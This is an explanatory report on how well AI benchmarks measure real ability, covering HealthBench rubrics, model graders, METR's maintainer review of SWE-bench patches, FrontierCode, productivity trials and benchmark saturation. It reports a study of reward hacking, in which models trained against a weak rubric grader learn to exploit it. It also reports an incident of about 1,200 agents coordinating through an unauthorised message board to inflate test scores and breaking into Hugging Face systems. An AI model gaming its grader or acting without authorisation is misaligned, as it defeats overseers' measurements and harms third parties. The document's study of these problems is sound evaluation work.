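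Any particular penalty for wrong answers is also somewhat arbitrary. Inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a weight limit for a lift, and one penalty can't suit both errors. The benchmark makers' choice of penalty can also decide which model ranks higher. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while model B gets 45 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 50. If a right answer earns one point, A wins when there is no penalty, but B wins when each wrong answer loses more than about 0.43 points. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing each model with several penalties to see whether it adjusts its caution to the penalty.

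The three categories of right, wrong and no answer also leave out many of the ways people express doubt. "Probably in the autumn" may be more useful than either a precise guess or a refusal. Long answers are even harder to classify, since a biography can contain one small error or twenty serious ones.

Some developers have begun to report scores that penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. This score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. They consider it better than plain accuracy, though not right for every use.

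### Rubrics and HealthBench

Penalties work best for questions with one short answer. If someone asks whether to worry about a child's fever, many replies could be good, and a single reply could be good in some ways and poor in others. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades each reply against a rubric written for that conversation.

According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, most of them generated by language models, and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries and 26 specialties (*Medmarks*, 2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Positive criteria describe what a good reply should include, and negative ones describe mistakes. In an example from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply gets −8 points for advising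 a patient who has missed a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, to take a double dose.

A grader decides separately whether the reply meets each criterion. The score for the conversation is

points of all criteria met / sum of the positive points.

A reply's score can be negative if the reply makes enough of the listed mistakes. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, with anything below zero raised to zero.

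### One answer marked by hand

The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark maintained by the UK's AI Security Institute, illustrates the marking with a woman of 45 who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she fears needles and low blood sugar. The illustration has six criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 |
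| Explains how to monitor her safety | +7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 |
| Tells her to consult a professional about the dose | +4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 |

Suppose a model replies, "Your tablets no longer control your blood sugar well enough, so your doctor suggests insulin. The needles on modern pens are very fine, and most people hardly feel them. Test your blood sugar before each meal, and keep glucose tablets with you in case it falls too low."

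The reply earns 5 + 6 + 7 = 18 of the 22 positive points, or 82%. Adding a sentence that tells her to ask her doctor about the dose would raise the score to 100%.

If that complete reply also contained an invented statistic, it would lose 8 points and score 14/22, or 64%. A second invented statistic would not lower the score further, because the grader has already marked the criterion as met. A complete reply with no invented statistics would still score 100% if it scolded her for letting her diabetes get worse, because no criterion covers rudeness.

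An honest reply that explained only the reason for insulin and the safety checks would get 12/22, or 55%, so the rubric ranks it below the fuller reply with the invented statistic. Many doctors would disagree with that ranking, and raising the penalty for the invented statistic from 8 points to 11 would reverse it. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, requires answers to reach set thresholds, so that points on some criteria don't simply make up for gaps on others.

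In HealthBench overall, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy and 8% communication quality, according to Inspect Evals. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13%. Those who could use OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored 48%, about the same as the models alone. The low unaided score may reflect what the rubrics reward more than what the doctors know, since a busy doctor is unlikely to write a reply that covers a dozen points.

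### A model as the grader

A full run of HealthBench requires tens of thousands of judgements, so a language model, GPT-4.1, makes them. Agnoli and colleagues compared its judgements with those of physicians on 3,000 randomly chosen examples, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the verdicts "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. This matches OpenAI's original finding that the model agrees with physicians at least as well as they agree among themselves.

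The physicians' own score also shows that many criteria are open to interpretation. Whether a reply "addresses" a fear of needles depends on how much reassurance the reader expects. And good average agreement does not mean the grader's mistakes are spread evenly. If the grader is too generous to long, confident replies, for example, models that write them will score higher.

The choice of grader can change HealthBench scores noticeably. Inspect Evals normally grades with a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini. GPT-3.5 Turbo then scored 22% instead of the 16% in OpenAI's paper, GPT-4o stayed at 32%, and o3 fell from 60% to 50.5%. On a harder set of 1,000 conversations, of which Inspect Evals used 250, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 2% to 20.5%. The smaller samples used for o3 and Claude could explain part of these changes, but the standard errors of those scores are only about 2 points. Low scores rose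 and high scores fell, as the formula for faulty tests predicts for any grader that errs in both directions. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable, even when the conversations and criteria are identical.

### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. This lets them use reinforcement learning for open-ended advice as well as for mathematics and programming, where an answer key or software tests can supply the reward.

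The guessing argument applies here too. Suppose an extra sentence has a 10% chance of earning 5 points and a 20% chance of being false. If no criterion penalises false statements, including the sentence adds 0.5 points on average. With a penalty of 8 points, the average becomes 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1, so leaving the sentence out is better. A model trained on a rubric that only lists things to include should learn to write long replies that mention as many of them as possible.

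Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at the data company Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the score used in training without achieving what the score was meant to measure. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical questions and another on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. They ran each training once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three leading models from different companies marked the replies but played no part in the training.

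To find out whether the models were exploiting the grader, the researchers looked at criteria that a reply had just begun to meet, according to the training grader. They measured the share of these that the whole panel rejected. With the weak grader, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%.

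Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required several things and the reply contained only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something the reply only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic.

The difference also appeared on HealthBench, which neither model had trained on. When the medical model was trained with the weak grader, its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score kept rising until the end of training.

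### When the replies satisfy the rubric but get worse

Accurate grading did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with the strong grader with the original model. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. Average marks on a scale from 1 to 7 suggest why:

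| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

In a sample of 500 questions, about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things a reply should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% was for checking that statements were true or that unwanted content was absent. During training, the share of content criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria they met on truth and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The replies also grew much longer and contained more false claims. HealthBench's own rubrics are less lopsided, with 76% of the weight on content to include and 22.5% on truth and things to avoid.

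The experiment doesn't prove that this imbalance caused the decline, since the researchers did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each training set-up only once. The panel's marks on individual criteria agreed well with those of human experts, but this is weak evidence that experts would share its overall preferences.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar result in medical models with 4 billion parameters. Training raised the models' coverage of the listed items by 5 points, but their score on separate criteria for appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. One trained model's answer to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

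### What reduces the problem

The best-measured remedy is a better grader. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the strong grader wrongly credited about one-seventh as many criteria as the weak one. In a comparison of all four training runs, overall quality also fell less with the strong grader, by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. But the strong grader costs much more to use, and the original models still won most of the comparisons made without a rubric.

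Stopping earlier also helps if the developer knows when to stop. Under the weak grader, the training reward couldn't show when to stop, because it kept rising long after the panel's marks had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no outside grader. The model writes replies with the rubric in view, and the researchers then measure the probability the same model assigns to those replies without the rubric. As the model learns the rubric's criteria during training, this probability gets closer to the probability it assigns with the rubric in view. When the gap stops shrinking, further training is probably no longer helping. In all four runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's marks.

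*Rubric Dropout* (2026) changes the reward by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step. This should make it harder for the model to exploit particular criteria, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. Adding or rewriting criteria can cover such faults. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors during training to revise criteria and change their weights, while keeping the original requirements.

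### The case for fixed rubrics

A rubric at least puts the grading standard in writing. Mahmoud and colleagues could compare the weight given to including facts with the weight given to avoiding errors only because every criterion and its points were written down. If a judge just gives a reply 7 out of 10, nobody can check whether the score reflects length or accuracy. Judges without a rubric may have preferred the untrained models for good reasons, but their preferences are harder to examine than a list of criteria.

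Other researchers can also apply the same rubrics to systems that the rubric writers never considered. Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026 and marked the AI-written summaries that appeared above the search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where a rubric listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries contained one. The completeness mark is low partly because search summaries are meant to be short. Since the marks are separate, a reader can allow for this and give more weight to the figures for accuracy and harmful claims.

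Rubrics are also easier to correct than many other graders. If physicians find that replies have become too long, they can add a criterion for length and mark the stored replies again without rerunning the old models. Scores under the old and new rubrics would not be comparable, but each model would have both. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same judge marked the same replies against two sets of criteria, and the replies had improved by the coverage criteria but become worse by the physicians' criteria.

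## Comparisons with results outside the benchmark

An audit can find answers that a benchmark marks wrongly, but it can't show how a score relates to results that people would accept or use. Showing that requires a second standard, which the benchmark's makers did not set. The simplest comparison keeps the tasks and changes only the judge. Like Q − T in the earlier notation, it measures the difference between what a grader accepts and what users would accept, but on the benchmark's own mix of tasks.

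### Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of this kind for SWE-bench Verified. It recruited two maintainers of the machine learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 items. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the 31 that had failed to check whether good patches were failing the tests.

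The maintainers reviewed patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood at the time of each issue, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. Each batch contained only one patch per issue, so reviewers did not see solutions to the same issue side by side. METR also deleted stray debugging files from the models' patches, because nobody had told the models to clean up.

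Reviewers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also asked the maintainers to review 47 of the original human-written fixes. The projects had merged all of them, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. The correction is exact if reviewers reject 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because a maintainer could have recognised a fix that the project had already merged.

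On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the items. The maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 points lower before the correction and 24 points lower after it. By these figures, maintainers would reject over 60% of the passing patches without the correction and a little over 40% with it. In its summary, METR says roughly half would not be merged.

The correction is based on only 47 human fixes, so the 68% has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's margins of error don't include. The gap would still be large if the true rate for human fixes were 61% (a gap of about 22 points) or 75% (about 28 points).

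METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. When it reviewed the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, it found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. OpenAI's audit found unfair tests much more often, but OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a good solution, while METR checked whether the patches that had failed were good. A model can fail an unfair test with a patch that was bad anyway.

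### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches contained bugs or did not solve the reported problem, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 improved on 3.7 Sonnet, because fewer of its patches failed the tests and more had only quality faults, but its acceptance rate was almost the same. A count of accepted patches can therefore miss progress that shows up in the test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

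METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. METR expects that better instructions could remove many of the quality problems. However, the review was also more lenient than usual, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The results do show that a benchmark score of 60% does not mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues without further help.

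The evidence on the rate of improvement is weaker. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The difference also varied by project. Acceptance rose 21 points a year more slowly than the test score on Sphinx, but 12 points a year faster on scikit-learn. It is therefore unclear whether the gap was widening. The study included no models from 2026.

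### FrontierCode and the maintainers' standard

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, tries to grade code by whether a maintainer would merge it. The first version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and turned their judgement into lists of criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

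Besides running ordinary tests, the software checks whether the patch changes more than it needs to and whether the tests the model wrote fail on the old code, as useful tests should. A language model grades qualities such as readability. It can also adapt the hidden tests to the names used in the patch, which avoids the naming problem in SWE-bench Verified.

In one task, the model has to send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, so the patch would pass a test of behaviour. But if a programmer later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, only the first line would go to the new destination. One of the blockers requires the whole message to go through the function, so this patch scores zero.

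The second version, released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). It also puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning requirements that a good programmer would infer from the request and the code. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a related place, the model should fix it in both places. Brand and Denain had called a SWE-bench item faulty for requiring this kind of inference, but FrontierCode 2.0 treats it as part of the task.

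Maintainers put their judgement into the criteria when they wrote the tasks, but software and a language model now apply those criteria to new models' patches, and no maintainer reads the patches. The outside standard has therefore become part of another fixed benchmark, which developers can train towards and whose criteria can miss faults. Checking whether maintainers would welcome a patch that meets every criterion would require showing them such patches, as METR did.

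Lu and colleagues report that, in their own analysis, FrontierCode accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro. Outsiders can't easily check this because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI reviewed the version before 2.0 on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page and gave the verdict "Not enough info".

Cognition also competes on its own benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) announced a coding model that it had made by training Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, further with reinforcement learning. The release of the second version offers a small retest of that model:

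| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 went from 5.8 points on the older tasks to 6.2 on the harder ones, so the gain from Cognition's training carried over, though the same company built both versions of the benchmark by much the same method. SWE-2 did fall from third place to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared, which might suggest that its training had suited the older tasks too closely, but Kimi K3 lost just as much. Scores on the new version have already begun to rise. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

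### How much time developers save

A benchmark usually tests a model working alone, so its score doesn't show how much faster a person works with the model's help. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an early 2025 trial by METR that tested this and is now mainly of historical interest. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and they were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

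The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Even afterwards, they believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. The slowdown surprised METR too, because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR later wrote that the maintainers' rejections make the slowdown slightly less surprising.

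Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. Several of these were specific to the setting, where experts worked on large, mature projects with high standards. The team warned that AI could still be useful in other settings and that later models might speed up the same developers.

Later evidence points that way, but METR could not measure the size of the change. It began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

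By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. If AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's work and 60% on the other half, and the developer submits only tasks from the first half, the trial will measure a saving of 10% instead of the true average of 35%. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took. METR concluded that its estimates of the time saved were probably too low and began to redesign the study.

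Asking people to estimate their own gains avoids these problems, but the estimates can be wrong. Developers in the first trial misjudged even the direction of the effect. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

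A newer design gives everyone AI and varies the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that a newer model can be more useful to its users. But the pilot involved a single task and had no group without AI, so it can't show the total effect of using AI.

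Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but software output did not rise in proportion. With AI agents, code review caused the delay, as it took longer and more often led to revisions. METR's maintainers had found the same kind of work left to do in patches that passed every test.

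### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of benchmark gains coming before, or together with, real results. By October 2025, all models together had solved little more than half of FrontierMath. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra alone had nearly a full score on the benchmark's hardest tier. OpenAI said at the release that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

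Unsolved problems make a good outside check because nobody has the answers. A model can't have memorised them, and there is no answer key with mistakes in it. Epoch AI has built two sets of such problems:

- FrontierMath: Open Problems began in January 2026 and had grown to 50 problems by 31 July. Professional mathematicians had made serious attempts at all of them. Epoch AI reported that AI had solved three.
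- FrontierMath Erdős, announced in September, has 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August. A system has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. The statements are written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof.

OpenAI's release on 6 October was much larger. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's October 2026 report *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. OpenAI withdrew three preprints the next day because of a sign error. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and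 the proof is checked in Lean*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

Models also became good at problems outside FrontierMath, which would not be expected if their scores had risen only because of leaked answers or familiarity with the benchmark's style. The benchmark was therefore measuring a real improvement in mathematics. It also served as a warning, because scores were rising quickly while AI had still made few contributions to research.

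But this doesn't show that a FrontierMath score predicts how many open problems a model will solve. Scores and the number of solved problems rose over the same months, but so did the amount of mathematics that people attempted with AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, with 6% crediting it with a substantial contribution to the research. More attempts produce more solutions even if the models stay the same. A model that can solve one open problem in a thousand has only about a 5% chance of solving any in a set of 50, but would solve four on average in a set of 4,000.

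GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, while OpenAI's unreleased model solved or advanced about 9% of the open problems it tried. A FrontierMath problem has a short answer that its author already knows, so known methods must be enough to reach it. An open problem may need an argument that nobody has thought of, and it may be false as stated. In July, Epoch AI still described AI's best contributions to mathematics as applications of known techniques. The FrontierMath score did not indicate which open problems would be solved in the following months, or when.

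A direct test would give many models both FrontierMath problems and open problems under the same budget, then check whether the models with higher FrontierMath scores solve more of the open problems. The Erdős set makes this comparison possible because its budget is fixed. FrontierMath's hardest tier is saturated, so it no longer helps much with this comparison.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case for a benchmark. A proof is judged by the same standard inside and outside the test, and a mathematician doesn't need permission to work on a problem, whereas most paid work differs in both respects.

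### What self-contained tasks leave out

In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) separate two reasons why work can be hard. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is when the aim, the materials and the authority to act are all given. Organisational difficulty arises when a worker has to find these things, reconcile them or get them from other people. A task can be high in one and low in the other.

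Their main example is an employee who has to settle some staff members' official service dates after two companies merge. The calculation may be trivial, but the rules could be spread over a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these may conflict, some of the information may be confidential, and a deadline affects whom to ask first. A benchmark would typically put all the relevant documents in the prompt and ask for the date, which leaves only the calculation.

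The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a model does the calculation correctly 90% of the time once it has the right information, but obtains that information only 60% of the time. It then completes 54% of such jobs. If training raises the first figure to 99%, the benchmark score goes up by 9 points and the share of completed jobs by about 5. Raising the second figure to 90% would bring the share of completed jobs to 81% without changing the benchmark score at all. (The numbers are invented.)

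Barres and colleagues checked 522 prominent benchmarks for six organisational conditions. They took the benchmarks from two public indices, papers that leading conferences had singled out, and the reports of five AI companies. Only 118 (23%) were described as including any of the conditions.

| Condition | Benchmarks that include it |
|---|---|
| Other people or systems hold the information, or sources conflict | 66 (13%) |
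| Circumstances change during the work | 45 (9%) |
| People have different interests or face different consequences | 44 (8%) |
| The work depends on timing, order or waiting | 34 (7%) |
| Somebody else has the right to decide or approve | 27 (5%) |
| The task depends on other tasks | 19 (4%) |

Even these benchmarks usually include a simple form of the condition. Where information is scattered, the model most often has to reconcile documents it has already received. A colleague holds the information it needs in only 4 of the 66 cases. Of the 27 benchmarks that involve authority, 11 give the model a written policy to follow. In a company, authority can change during a task, for example when a purchase exceeds a spending limit and needs a manager's approval. Benchmarks that always grant authority in the prompt don't test whether the model notices when it lacks authority.

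Benchmark tasks usually state the aim as well. FrontierCode 2.0 partly tests vaguer requests, since a model has to infer what a maintainer wants from the request and the code. But the model doesn't have to discover that two managers want different things and get them to agree.

The figures come from a language model that read the papers describing the benchmarks, not the tasks themselves, so some benchmarks may include conditions that their papers don't mention. Tests with more organisational content exist, but they are seldom prominent. Barres and colleagues looked at 523 papers on benchmarks that involve organisations or games, and 77% included at least one of the conditions. The conditions have also become more common in prominent benchmarks. Only 1 of the 49 published before 2023 included any, compared with 33% of those published in 2026.

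The lack of a benchmark for some kind of work also doesn't prove that models are bad at it. Barres and colleagues point to an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board to raise their scores on a test, and eventually broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were able to organise themselves, although nobody had approved what they were doing.

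Researchers can measure organisational difficulty by keeping a task the same and changing only the conditions. The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench compares an agent that can do everything itself with one that has to guide a user through some of the steps. Agents succeed substantially less often when they have to rely on the user.

Realistic professional tasks don't necessarily include these conditions. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects, such as architecture and animation, and human judges compare the results with work by paid professionals. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. By Barres and colleagues' count, the index includes none of the six conditions, because the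 agent works alone with all its materials supplied. The low rates must have other causes, and a client who doesn't give clear answers would add another.

To get closer to ordinary employment, Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standard it expects of employees. The models had to gather context and use tools as the staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average of 65% of the rubric. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the employee standard. The overall marks can't show how much of the shortfall came from missing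 context and how much from the work itself. Epoch AI could find out by rerunning the tasks with all the background supplied.

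## Patterns across many benchmarks

Statistics across many benchmarks can show which problems are common and whether scores in different fields rise together. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks for language models to find how many were saturated and what those had in common.

By their definition, a saturated benchmark's leading scores are not only too close to tell apart but also near the highest level it seems to allow. To measure the closeness, they take the gap between the first and fifth scores on a leaderboard and divide it by the gap's standard error. If the result is R, then

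saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation, and near 0 when the gap is large. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. That gap was 0.3 standard errors, so the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, the gap was 11.4 points and the index was 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues class an index of 0.7 or more as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

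That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items in the formula with its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. The 500 items of MATH-500 therefore count as about 22. If all 500 counted, the gap would be 1.4 standard errors and the index would be 0.14, which is in the low class. When the researchers used the full number of items for every benchmark, the order stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, out of five. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

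A high index also doesn't mean models have nearly solved the benchmark. LiveBench, which regularly adds new questions, had an index of 0.99 although its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. A new kind of model might separate the scores again. But their index can't distinguish stagnation from saturation, because it uses the best score so far in place of the highest possible score.

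### Age, size and authorship

Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. When the researchers analysed all the properties together, age and the number of items had the most consistent links with saturation. The link with size comes partly from how the index is calculated, since more items make the standard error smaller, which lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. But the link also reflects a real advantage of larger tests, which can detect smaller differences between models.

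Several features that might help a benchmark resist saturation had no clear effect. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which may explain the difference.

Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, including ARC-AGI, still separated the leading models after years of use. Experts may write harder questions or check them more carefully. However, the cause is uncertain because the groups differed in age and the researchers did not assign benchmarks to experts or crowdworkers at random. Scores on the newer versions of ARC-AGI have also risen sharply since the study.

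### Why hidden questions seemed to make no difference

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and hidden test data. They conclude that benchmark makers should not rely on hiding test data alone to keep a benchmark useful.

But only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden data. Suppose hiding the data halved the chance of saturation, from 50% to 25%. Two or more of the four would still be saturated about 26% of the time, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit. Makers may also be more likely to hide a benchmark's questions when they expect developers to target it, and those benchmarks might have saturated even faster if their questions had been public.

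The index also measures saturation, while secrecy is meant to make high scores more believable. Even when the answers are hidden, models can get better at the task or, as with ARC-AGI, be trained on similar material. If five models can all solve nearly every question without having seen the answers, the benchmark is still saturated. In that case, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, saturation is good news about the models.

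### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark can compare models only over a limited range, because very weak models all score near the bottom and very strong ones near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined about 40 benchmarks to place about 200 models on one scale, including models that had no benchmark in common. Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

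The method is a form of item response theory in which a whole benchmark takes the place of a single question. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with abilities near 145.4, but WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

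Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so the software estimates them all together from the scores. A small invented example shows how this connects models that took different tests. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1:

| | Score on benchmark X | Score on benchmark Y | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not tested | 130 |
| Model B | 88% | 27% | 140 |
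| Model C | not tested | 50% | 150 |

With this slope, a model that scores 73% is 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 88% is 20 points above it. A is therefore 10 points below B. On Y, B is 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty and C is level with it, so C is 10 points above B and 20 above A. A and C can be compared even though they never took the same test, because B took both X and Y. If A's ability is set at 130, X has a difficulty of 120 and Y has a difficulty of 150.

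The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because real scores never fit the curves exactly, Epoch AI calculates a range of plausible values for each model and publishes their average with a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjustment for guessing and similar effects, since scores near either end give little information about ability.

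### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. It also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167.

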